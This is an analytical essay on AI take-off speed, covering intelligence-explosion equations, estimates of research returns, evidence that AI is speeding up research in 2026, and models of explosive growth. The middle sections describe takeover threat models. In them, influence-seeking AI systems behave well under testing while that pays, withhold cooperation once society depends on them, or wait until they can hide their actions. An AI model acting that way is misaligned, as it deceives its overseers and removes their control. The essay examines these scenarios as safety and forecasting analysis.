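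The precedent is good evidence that power can change hands in a stagnant economy, but weaker evidence about how abruptly this can happen. Conquest on that scale took about two centuries and was greatly helped by diseases to which Indigenous Americans had no immunity. There was also no single decisive moment. Kokotajlo thinks the outcome was open in 1000 and fairly clear by 1700.

### Five per cent until the end

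Yudkowsky's prediction that world growth would stay near 5% a year until everyone died rests largely on the same idea of delay, with more emphasis on regulation. He argued in 2021 that an AI able to design a vaccine in an hour would change very little, because nearly all the delay comes from getting permission to sell it. He thought more house building and immigration could double world output without any AI, but governments restrict both, so he saw no reason to expect them to let AI do it. In another of his examples, a company has the technology to produce a true self-driving car, but the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved it.

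Christiano thought this generalised too much from heavily regulated industries. AI could also improve factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips, mining equipment and power lines, and he thought it improbable that every country would refuse. Even a few willing countries could grow very fast. He thought it very likely that world output would rise by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that 10% growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would look like the beginning of Christiano's forecast coming true. There is no equivalent test in Yudkowsky's favour, because he could win such a bet only after everyone was dead.

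Christiano was never certain that output would give a warning. According to Alexander, he put the chance of a fast take-off at about one in three, and later raised it to between 40 and 50%, using his own output test to define "fast". Most of the increase came from cases that would only just fail the test. He put the chance that AI would jump from economically unimportant to overwhelming at less than 10%.

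### How small a dangerous project could be

Kokotajlo's AI that costs a million dollars a day would cost $365 million a year, or about 0.0004% of world output. World output usually grows by 3% a year, which is about $3 trillion, or $340 million an hour, so running the AI for a year would cost little more than the amount world output grows in an hour.

In another of his scenarios, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. A thousand copies running continuously would cost $88 billion a year.

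| Project | Cost per year | Share of world output | World growth if all of it were new that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI at $1 million a day | $365 million | 0.0004% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 copies at $10,000 an hour | $88 billion | 0.09% | 3.1% |
| A trillion-dollar project | $1 trillion | 1% | 4% |

Even the thousand copies would raise growth by less than it normally varies from year to year. A statistician with only world output figures would probably notice nothing until a project cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

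The arithmetic shows only that a dangerous project could go unnoticed in the growth figures. Christiano's argument is about the surrounding industry, which he expected to earn and spend trillions of dollars by then. Yudkowsky thought hundreds of billions might be enough. But even if an industry spending a trillion dollars a year doubled its number of AI systems, nobody could tell from world output which of them was dangerous.

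### AI's effect on growth so far

AI's abilities have risen much faster than its measured effect on the economy. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) report that the difficulty of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that pace, difficulty rises about 11-fold over 2025 and 2026, while world output, growing at its usual 3% a year, rises by 6%. The paper also cites a test of ten areas of thinking, such as memory and mathematics, on which GPT-4 scored 27% in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025.

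Much of the growth that economists could link to AI in 2025 came from building it rather than using it. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4% of the American economy in the first half of that year but accounted for 92% of its growth. The figure probably exaggerates AI's importance, because the category includes much besides AI and because, as Furman noted, lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would have raised growth elsewhere without the boom. Building data centres also raises output immediately, whether or not the AI inside them makes anyone more productive.

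The difficulty of the tasks AI can do is not directly comparable to its economic output. An AI that can do tasks eleven times as difficult may still be unable to do most people's jobs, and may add little to output until it can. Kokotajlo and Christiano can therefore both explain what has happened. Kokotajlo would expect a long delay between ability and growth, while Christiano would expect AI's share of the economy to start small and then multiply quickly. The evidence does show that growth is not an up-to-date measure of what AI can do, since anyone relying on it would have concluded that very little changed in these two years.

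For a catastrophe to come before growth speeds up, AI has to go from commercially useful to able to take power in less time than the economy needs to adopt it. If AI spread as slowly as electricity did through American factories, its abilities could rise over twenty years, without a jump, and the catastrophe could still come first. If companies adopted AI within months, its abilities would have to rise within months too, which would be a fast take-off by most definitions but still wouldn't require a jump.

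### Losing influence a little at a time

In 2019, Christiano described a catastrophe that might have no single moment of takeover. He began by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. An AI can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can count how often it succeeds. It can't learn this way to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because the answer may not be clear for decades.

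In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", AI pursues measurable goals much more powerfully as it improves. A police force might use it to lower the number of reported crimes, and a company to raise its profits. At first people notice and correct the system when the measure no longer matches what they want. Later the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without AI, which is also pursuing a measurable goal. Some countries may try to stop, but they fall behind economically and militarily. Many people become richer for a while, and intellectuals argue about whether anything is wrong.

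The second half of his account is more violent. Training may produce some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well as long as good behaviour brings them more influence, so tests that reward good behaviour do not remove them. Eventually society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster causes a few systems to fail, and the influence-seeking ones no longer have a reason to cooperate, so military leaders' orders, for example, might not be carried out.

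The gradual loss of influence needs no discontinuity at any point. The breakdown is sudden, but a smooth increase in dependence on AI systems can lead to it by changing what those systems gain by cooperating. Yudkowsky's example of the AI that waits until it can hide everything follows the same logic.

Christiano has said that the problems are worse when progress is fast, and that the gradual part might last only a year or so because he expected very rapid growth by then. But his argument does not depend on that speed, because people could become equally dependent on AI over fifty years.

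He has also explained why humans might be unable to reverse the process. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world, meaning AI systems, would not want humans to undo the changes. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he described the most likely danger as a world in which very few humans understand the most important fields. AI systems would not have to outwit alert and well-informed humans in such a world, because humans would no longer be following what was going on.

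### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues developed a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which depends less on AI systems having hostile goals. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI can fill all these roles more cheaply, institutions can neglect people without consequences for themselves.

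Voting and consumer choice would still exist, but they could weaken too. A government that collected most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care about voters, and one with automated police would have less to fear from protesters. These losses could reinforce one another, because rich companies influence politics and culture, which in turn affect who becomes rich. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose control over their future even if AI improved only in small steps.

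Oil-rich states are a partial example of how this could work. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens, and many of them are undemocratic. Norway is an important exception, as it was a stable democracy before it discovered oil in the North Sea and has remained one. If good institutions are already in place, they may therefore survive, at least for a few decades, after a government loses the dependence on its citizens that helped to create them.

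None of this requires unusual growth. Suppose world output keeps growing at its recent rate of 3% a year for 40 years, while the share that pays for human labour falls from half to 1%. Output more than triples, but total earnings from work fall by over 90%, even though labour's share falls by only about 9% of its value each year. People might still live well on pensions, dividends or benefits, but they would depend on institutions that no longer needed them.

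### How strong is the gradual case?

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the first half of Christiano's 2019 account is likely enough to worry about. The account assumes that AI will widen the gap between our ability to pursue measurable goals and our ability to pursue others, far more than human institutions already do. Companies have long chased profits and officials have long chased targets, and societies have usually limited the damage. AI could also help people reason about goals that are hard to measure, which would strengthen society's ability to limit the damage even as AI adds to the pressures that cause it.

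A similar objection is that an intermediate state, in which AI is only partly trustworthy, would not last. People with fairly trustworthy AI would ask it to help them build more trustworthy AI and would soon fix the earlier problems, while people without trustworthy AI would lose control quickly, not over decades. This is persuasive for problems that one developer can solve alone. It is less persuasive when everyone can see the problem but acting first is too risky, as when a country knows that its automated army is hard to control but fears a neighbour with a bigger one.

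Retired people show that influence does not always depend on work. They do little paid labour, yet in most democracies they vote in large numbers and politicians are careful not to offend them. But the workers, soldiers and officials around them are human, have retired parents, and expect to grow old themselves. AI systems would have none of these reasons to look after people, so their developers would have to give them others.

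O'Neill and colleagues blame an economic system that aims at endless growth. Its companies compete for profit and speed, and may train AI to pursue growth as a goal in itself. The authors propose treating AI as a common resource, capping the use of natural resources, and favouring AI tools that help people over systems that act on their own. These policies might slow the transfer of jobs and decisions to AI. They would do less about military competition, which would give governments a reason to automate even if their economies had stopped growing.

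Gradual disempowerment requires the least speed. People only have to become unnecessary faster than they build institutions that protect them anyway, and this process could take half a century. But that makes it harder to be sure the loss would be permanent, because fifty years of elections, strikes and scandals would give people many chances to recover some influence while they still had enough of it to matter. If AI becomes able to seize power within a few years of becoming useful, a sudden takeover could well come first, so gradual disempowerment matters most if AI improves slowly or mostly does what its owners want.

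## How fast could AI speed up AI research?

How soon AI becomes able to seize power depends on how fast it improves, and AI could speed up its own improvement by doing AI research. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this feedback loop, and economists and forecasters have since tried to measure its strength.

Software is the quickest part of the loop to improve. A company needs years to build a chip factory, but it can roll out a more efficient way of running its AI models to all its computers within days. Many models of an intelligence explosion therefore hold the number of chips fixed to test whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating.

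### The equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do with it. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let R be research effort. The standard equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general, is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for wasted effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work. The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, a doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

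Human researchers can keep A growing at a steady rate only if there are more and more of them. Once AI does all the research, R rises in step with A, because better software lets the same chips run more researchers. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains, a 2026 working paper by Davidson and three colleagues for the National Bureau of Economic Research uses this step to get explosive growth out of Jones's equation. Putting A in place of R makes the growth rate of A proportional to

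A^(λ − β).

Growth therefore accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Yudkowsky's keyhole for steady progress is r = 1. If r is only close to 1, progress can still be nearly steady, because the exponent λ − β is close to zero and the growth rate barely changes from one doubling to the next.

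### A worked example

If λ is 1, then β is 1/r, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. That factor is 0.89 at r = 1.2 and 1.35 at r = 0.7.

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before, so the ten doublings in a thousandfold gain together take 6.3 times as long as the first.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Thousandfold gain if the first doubling takes a month | Longest first doubling that allows a thousandfold gain in a day |
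|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years | 27 minutes |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months | 2.4 hours |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 3.8 hours |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | 7.3 hours |
| 4.0 | 0.59 | 2.5 months | 9.8 hours |

For a take-off to finish within a day at r = 1.2, AI would have to make the first doubling in under four hours. Even if ideas never became harder to find, so that each doubling took half as long as the last, the first would still have to take no more than about 12 hours. An overnight take-off therefore requires progress to be extremely fast already when the acceleration begins. By one estimate, the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every nine months, so the first doubling at r = 1.2 would have to be about 1,700 times as fast.

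If r is above 1, the equation eventually produces an overnight leap. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a month, the first thousandfold gain takes 6.3 months, the second takes two months and the third takes less than three weeks. The sixth is the first to take less than a day, and when it begins the software would already be a million billion times as efficient as at the start. Few people expect the equation to hold that far.

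A thousandfold gain in A lets the same chips do a thousand times as much AI work, which is different from making each AI a thousand times as clever or the economy a thousand times as large. Ord calls this increase in AI work a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from past growth rates. When software improves at a steady rate, the equation implies that r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that software efficiency doubles every 9.0 months and the number of research staff at leading AI companies doubles every 9.7 months. Dividing 9.7 by 9.0 gives an r of about 1.08.

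Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates. Forethought published two in 2025, one by Eth and Davidson and one by Davidson and Houlden. Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Ho and Whitfill (2025) give separate figures for different kinds of software.

| Estimate | Kind of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
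| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. With λ at 1, a thousandfold gain takes 21 times as long as the first doubling if r is 0.83, but only 3.5 times as long if r is 1.89.

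Tadepalli's estimate depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, and estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten. The falling price of running AI at a fixed level of performance suggests that efficiency rises 3.2-fold a year. But some of the researchers who made that estimate also retrained old designs with and without particular innovations, and found that most of the gains from 2012 to 2023 appeared only in larger models. Improvements that worked at any size amounted to about 9% a year, which would make r about 0.1. If most algorithmic progress depends on ever larger training runs, an explosion with a fixed number of chips would fizzle out.

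The standard equation also treats quantity as a substitute for quality. Tadepalli points out that it implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks, and AI has to both do more work per chip on the tasks it can already do and become able to do others. If AI only becomes more efficient, progress is limited by how fast people finish the tasks it can't do. A fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks if AI only becomes able to do new ones.

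Tadepalli measures the second kind of improvement with METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and each doubling automates an estimated 60% of the work that still required people. Slightly less than half of this growth came from better software, the part that would continue with a fixed number of chips. Even so, the returns to this kind of improvement come out at 3.45, well above the 1 that an explosion requires.

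Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. That figure reflects how uncertain the data are, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. At the central estimate, a fall of only about 6% in the returns to efficiency would rule one out. The answer could also change if the model included AI with better research judgement than any person, which would favour an explosion, or the computing power that experiments need.

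### Experiments

AI researchers learn most of what they know by training models and seeing what happens. If the number of chips is fixed, a million extra researchers may spend much of their time waiting to use them.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose research effort depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments, so that doubling only one of them raises effort by about 40%. Suppose also that this computing power has grown 4.5-fold a year, about as fast as the computing power behind the largest training runs. Total effort would then have grown faster than the number of staff, which lowers Tadepalli's r from 1.07 to about 0.78. In an explosion with a fixed number of chips, the number of researchers would rise but the computing power for experiments would not, so each doubling of A would take about 1.7 times as long as the last.

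Better software could ease this constraint, because more efficient training methods reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If that requirement halved each time A doubled, each doubling would take only 1.2 times as long as the last. AI researchers with good judgement might also need fewer experiments. But neither effect would raise r above 1 in this example, and nobody knows whether an equal split between people and computing power is right.

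Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the past year's evidence counts against the most pessimistic view, that extra labour makes almost no difference without extra computing power. AI has already sped up progress at one leading company without being limited by computing power. Davidson still finds it plausible that this limit will start to matter somewhat later, when there are more researchers relative to chips.

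### Training time

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice, researchers have to finish a better model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an extreme case in 1985. In his scenario, AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and after four years the speed becomes infinite. Ord shows that this result depends on the time per round of improvement shrinking to zero. If each round takes at least a fixed time, however short, progress may be extraordinarily fast but never becomes infinite.

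How long one round of improvement takes depends on what is being improved. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but a better method of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) takes months to produce results. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord expects the fastest kinds of improvement to run out quickly if everything else stays the same, because an AI that keeps rewriting its own instructions is still the same model.

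Suppose each generation takes three months and quadruples the level of software. A thousandfold gain then takes five generations, or 15 months. To make that gain in a day, AI would have to complete each generation in less than five hours, or find a thousandfold improvement that took only one generation.

Ord thinks an explosion would most plausibly have several phases. Progress would accelerate while AI replaced slow human work and shortened the time between AI generations. Once that time stopped falling, progress would continue at a very fast but steady rate, then eventually level off as improvements ran out. Rising growth rates in the first phase would therefore be weak evidence that the acceleration would continue. But Ord adds that the pace could still be dangerous after the acceleration ended. If AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, the world would still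 get a decade of progress every year.

### How long would it take?

Davidson thinks that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if it never accelerated after that. A threefold speed-up would shorten the first doubling from nine months to three. At r = 1.2, a thousandfold gain in software would then take 19 months, less than half the time the European Union took to pass the AI Act after it was proposed. At r = 0.7, it would take 13 years, which is longer than at today's pace because the calculation holds the number of chips fixed, while today's pace depends on buying more of them.

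Most published forecasts put the length of the take-off between several months and two years. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, the take-off from fully automated coding to superintelligence happens during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 and found that real progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026, further data had raised the figure to about 75%.

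The same forecasters maintain the AI Futures Model, which simulates how automation speeds up research. They have repeatedly brought its dates forward this year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would value more than all their human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the August revision, which brought the dates forward only slightly and added a new way of predicting automation, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies.

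The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had already sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of such a speedup by November. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also cite Davidson's simple model, in which superintelligence arrives about a year from now if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

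In these forecasts, the expected start of a take-off has changed much more than its expected length. The model gave the present situation less than a 4% chance, so its predictions about what comes next deserve some distrust, and its developers are still working out where it went wrong. Davidson is less confident than they are that automation would lead to accelerating progress, and thinks it "could go either way". Still, even a take-off that took a year would last 365 times as long as one that took a day.

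### Faster research in 2026

Lifland and colleagues relied most on an investigation by METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's combined index of AI benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributed most of the speed-up by October 2026 to AI and saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead.

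Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

Labour may be only part of what research needs. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet progress was only about twice as fast. If research effort had really risen 12-fold, λ would be about 0.3, and at r = 1.2 a thousandfold gain would take 8.6 times the first doubling time instead of 6.3. It is more likely that the staff overestimated their gains, as people often do, and that the newest model had not yet had time to affect the benchmarks.

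People remain central to AI research at OpenAI, but its AI agents are succeeding at more of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that their success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

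*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* treats such figures as a reason to distrust the forecasters. The length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and real research is messier. This is a good reason to think that full automation is further away than the trend implies. It is weaker evidence about the direction of change, since success on the longer tasks almost tripled in seven months.

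A test that METR ran in July measures more directly whether AI can speed up AI research. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to cut it further. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the best two managed gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while people spend roughly $2,500 on each 1%. The AI improvements were therefore real but small, and they cost about as much as people's or more. But volunteers had already heavily optimised the design the models started from, and the test came before GPT-6, so it may understate what current models can do.

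### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, tested on OpenAI's own code. A loss of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely next pieces of text. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to 2.1 choices.

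*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI would have needed almost seven years to get from a loss of 0.91 to 0.76 at the earlier rate, compared with about one year at the later rate.

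This does not mean that AI has been improving seven times as fast. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this a central objection in Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A Chinese technology site gives some of Kaplan's figures in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. They compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

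| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4o and o3, though their loss hardly changed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that even GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Progress before 2026 was therefore slow only in pretraining, and comparing recent progress with that period overstates the overall acceleration.

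The measurements may also be unreliable. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces, and the figures may not correct for this. Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because the recent models also made clear advances in mathematics and hacking over the same months.

A faster fall in loss may also have causes other than AI. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. LessWrong user gw (2026) goes further in *gw's Shortform* and argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, when OpenAI solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research at once and use computing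 power that was already available.

Pachocki nevertheless thinks AI could conceivably make a sudden wave of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics. If the recent acceleration came mainly from a backlog, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used it up. If AI is increasingly doing the research, loss should keep falling quickly even without an unusual increase in computing power. A slowdown would be harder to interpret. Some of the text is impossible to predict, so loss can't fall below some unknown minimum. As loss approaches that minimum, it will fall more slowly even if the models are improving faster than ever.

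## How fast could the whole economy grow?

Better AI software can spread within days, but cars, houses and power stations need factories, and a new factory usually takes a year or two to build. AI could therefore advance very quickly while the economy grew only a little faster than usual. Explosive growth would also require machines to replace most of the people who build and run things.

At present, investment adds machines much more easily than it adds workers. A factory that doubles its machines without hiring anyone gains little, because nobody is free to run the new ones. If AI and robots could do the work, factories could produce workers as well as machines. Some of these artificial workers could do research, and their ideas would make all the others more productive.

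Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out when these two effects would make growth accelerate. The condition is

β + ρ > 1.

β is the number of times output doubles when everything that investment can add doubles, with technology held fixed. It is about 0.3 today, because investment can add machines but not people. ρ is the number of times technology doubles when research effort doubles, and is about 0.32 for the American economy. Growth accelerates only if the two add up to more than 1, and today they add up to 0.62. If machines could replace workers, β would rise to about 1, since a company with twice as many factories and robots could make twice as much. The sum would then be about 1.32, and each doubling of inputs would multiply output by 2.5. Shortages of land or energy would lower β, but growth would still accelerate as long as β stayed above 0.68.

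This may also explain why growth sped up for most of history and then stopped accelerating. According to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke around 1880, when people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. AI workers could restore it, because a richer economy could always build more of them.

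### How fast machines can copy themselves

The simplest model leaves out new ideas altogether. Suppose an automated economy makes everything it needs, including its own robots. Let T be its payback time, meaning how long it takes to produce goods worth as much as all its own machines, buildings and power plants. If it reinvests a share s of its output, and nothing wears out, then

doubling time = 0.69 × T / s,

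where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. With a payback time of one year and everything reinvested, output doubles every eight months or so. If the economy reinvests only half, it doubles every 17 months.

American manufacturing gives a rough idea of T. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) uses official figures for 2022, when manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so T is about 2.1 years. If manufacturers reinvested everything and paid nothing for labour, their capital would double every 17 months. If they reinvested a fifth, doubling would take seven years, or about 10% growth a year. Forethought expects the first doublings to take about a year or less, because automated factories could run day and night and better management could raise their productivity two- to fourfold.

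*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar answer with much more detailed data. The American government publishes tables of what each of 402 industries buys from every other and how much equipment each one owns. Binder replaced the human workers in the 2017 tables with robots and computer chips, then calculated how fast the whole system could reproduce itself. In this model, physical output doubled about once a year. If the economy reinvested only half its output, output doubled every 20 months, and if it gave up fossil fuels, the fastest doubling time was closer to two years than one.

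Robots are a small part of what a growing economy must build. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy takes much longer to double because it also needs mines, buildings and power plants. For the same reason, growth would hardly slow if robots cost ten times as much. This partly answers Timothy B. Lee's objection that robots cost too much to repair, but not his objection that they lack anything as good as a human hand. Binder assumes that an AI able to do all remote work could also control robots well enough to do physical work with simpler hands.

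The beginning would be slower, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist. In Binder's simulation, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. People would see factories going up and machine tool prices rising long before output grew explosively.

Growth could then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and a thousandfold rise takes about five years and four months. Forethought thinks doublings could eventually take days or weeks, partly because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations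 in about six weeks. Animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but robots need computer chips, which animals don't have to make.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output grows by more than 30% a year if computing power that does one person's work costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. At 2023 prices, matching the brain's estimated computing power cost about $15,000, so investing a fifth of output would be just enough. If the brain does ten times as much computing as estimated, the cost rises to $150,000, and even an economy that invested everything would barely reach 30%. The price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold increase in about eight years. But the model leaves out the cost of robots, and nobody knows how much computing power an AI would need to replace a typical worker.

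### Growth modes

Robin Hanson's much faster estimate doesn't depend on any particular technology. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he divided two million years of estimated world output into three periods of roughly steady growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers. In his preferred model, it doubles every 6.3 years once industry has fully replaced farming. Each new "growth mode" was over a hundred times as fast as the one before.

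If growth speeds up in the next mode by as much as it did in one of the earlier ones, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's other model fits the record almost as well, but gives a doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, he estimated the next doubling time at about a month.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, because they are based on only three jumps, one of which is the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. The preferred model also implied that growth should have been speeding up around 2020 as the economy approached its 6.3-year doubling time, but world output grew more slowly in the decades before 2019 than in the 1960s and 1970s. The early data are even less reliable. One commenter on Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had fitted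 equations to the same history, wrote that with such bad data, sophisticated mathematics might give no more insight than ordinary argument.

Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a single curve to the long record of economic output, and the curve reached infinity in 2047. Davidson used this as a reason to take acceleration seriously, not as a forecast. When he adjusted for today's slow growth, the projected date of explosive growth moved back by about 40 years.

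The record shows that people would have been wrong to assume growth could never far exceed its previous range. But if there is another growth mode, the record gives little information about whether the economy would double every two weeks or every two years.

### The slowest task

Economists who doubt that growth will explode usually point to bottlenecks. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy compares the economy to an assembly line. If machines do half the jobs instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the line moves no faster. If the displaced workers can help with the remaining jobs, it moves twice as fast, which is still far from explosive growth.

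Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the slow jobs "weak links" and calculate how much they matter. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share a of the economy, while everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

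(1 / (1 − a))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. At that value, infinitely productive programmers would add less than 1% to output, because software is about 2% of the American economy. Perfectly automating half of all paid work, which makes up about a third of the economy, would add less than 20%.

The example leaves out Clancy's point that workers could move to the remaining tasks. If all the freed workers and machines could do so, the formula would gain an extra factor of 1 / (1 − a):

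| Share of the economy AI does perfectly | Output, σ = 0.3 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 0.3, if freed workers and machines move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.03 times |
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 72 times |

Even the largest number in the table is well short of a thousandfold rise, but a 72-fold rise within 15 years would still mean average growth of 33% a year. Similarly, Binder argues that if robots could do all but one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks.

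The value of σ is hard to measure. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily machines replace labour across the American economy. Values that high would make bottlenecks much weaker. But Jones and Tonetti's σ describes substitution between tasks, so the two numbers may differ.

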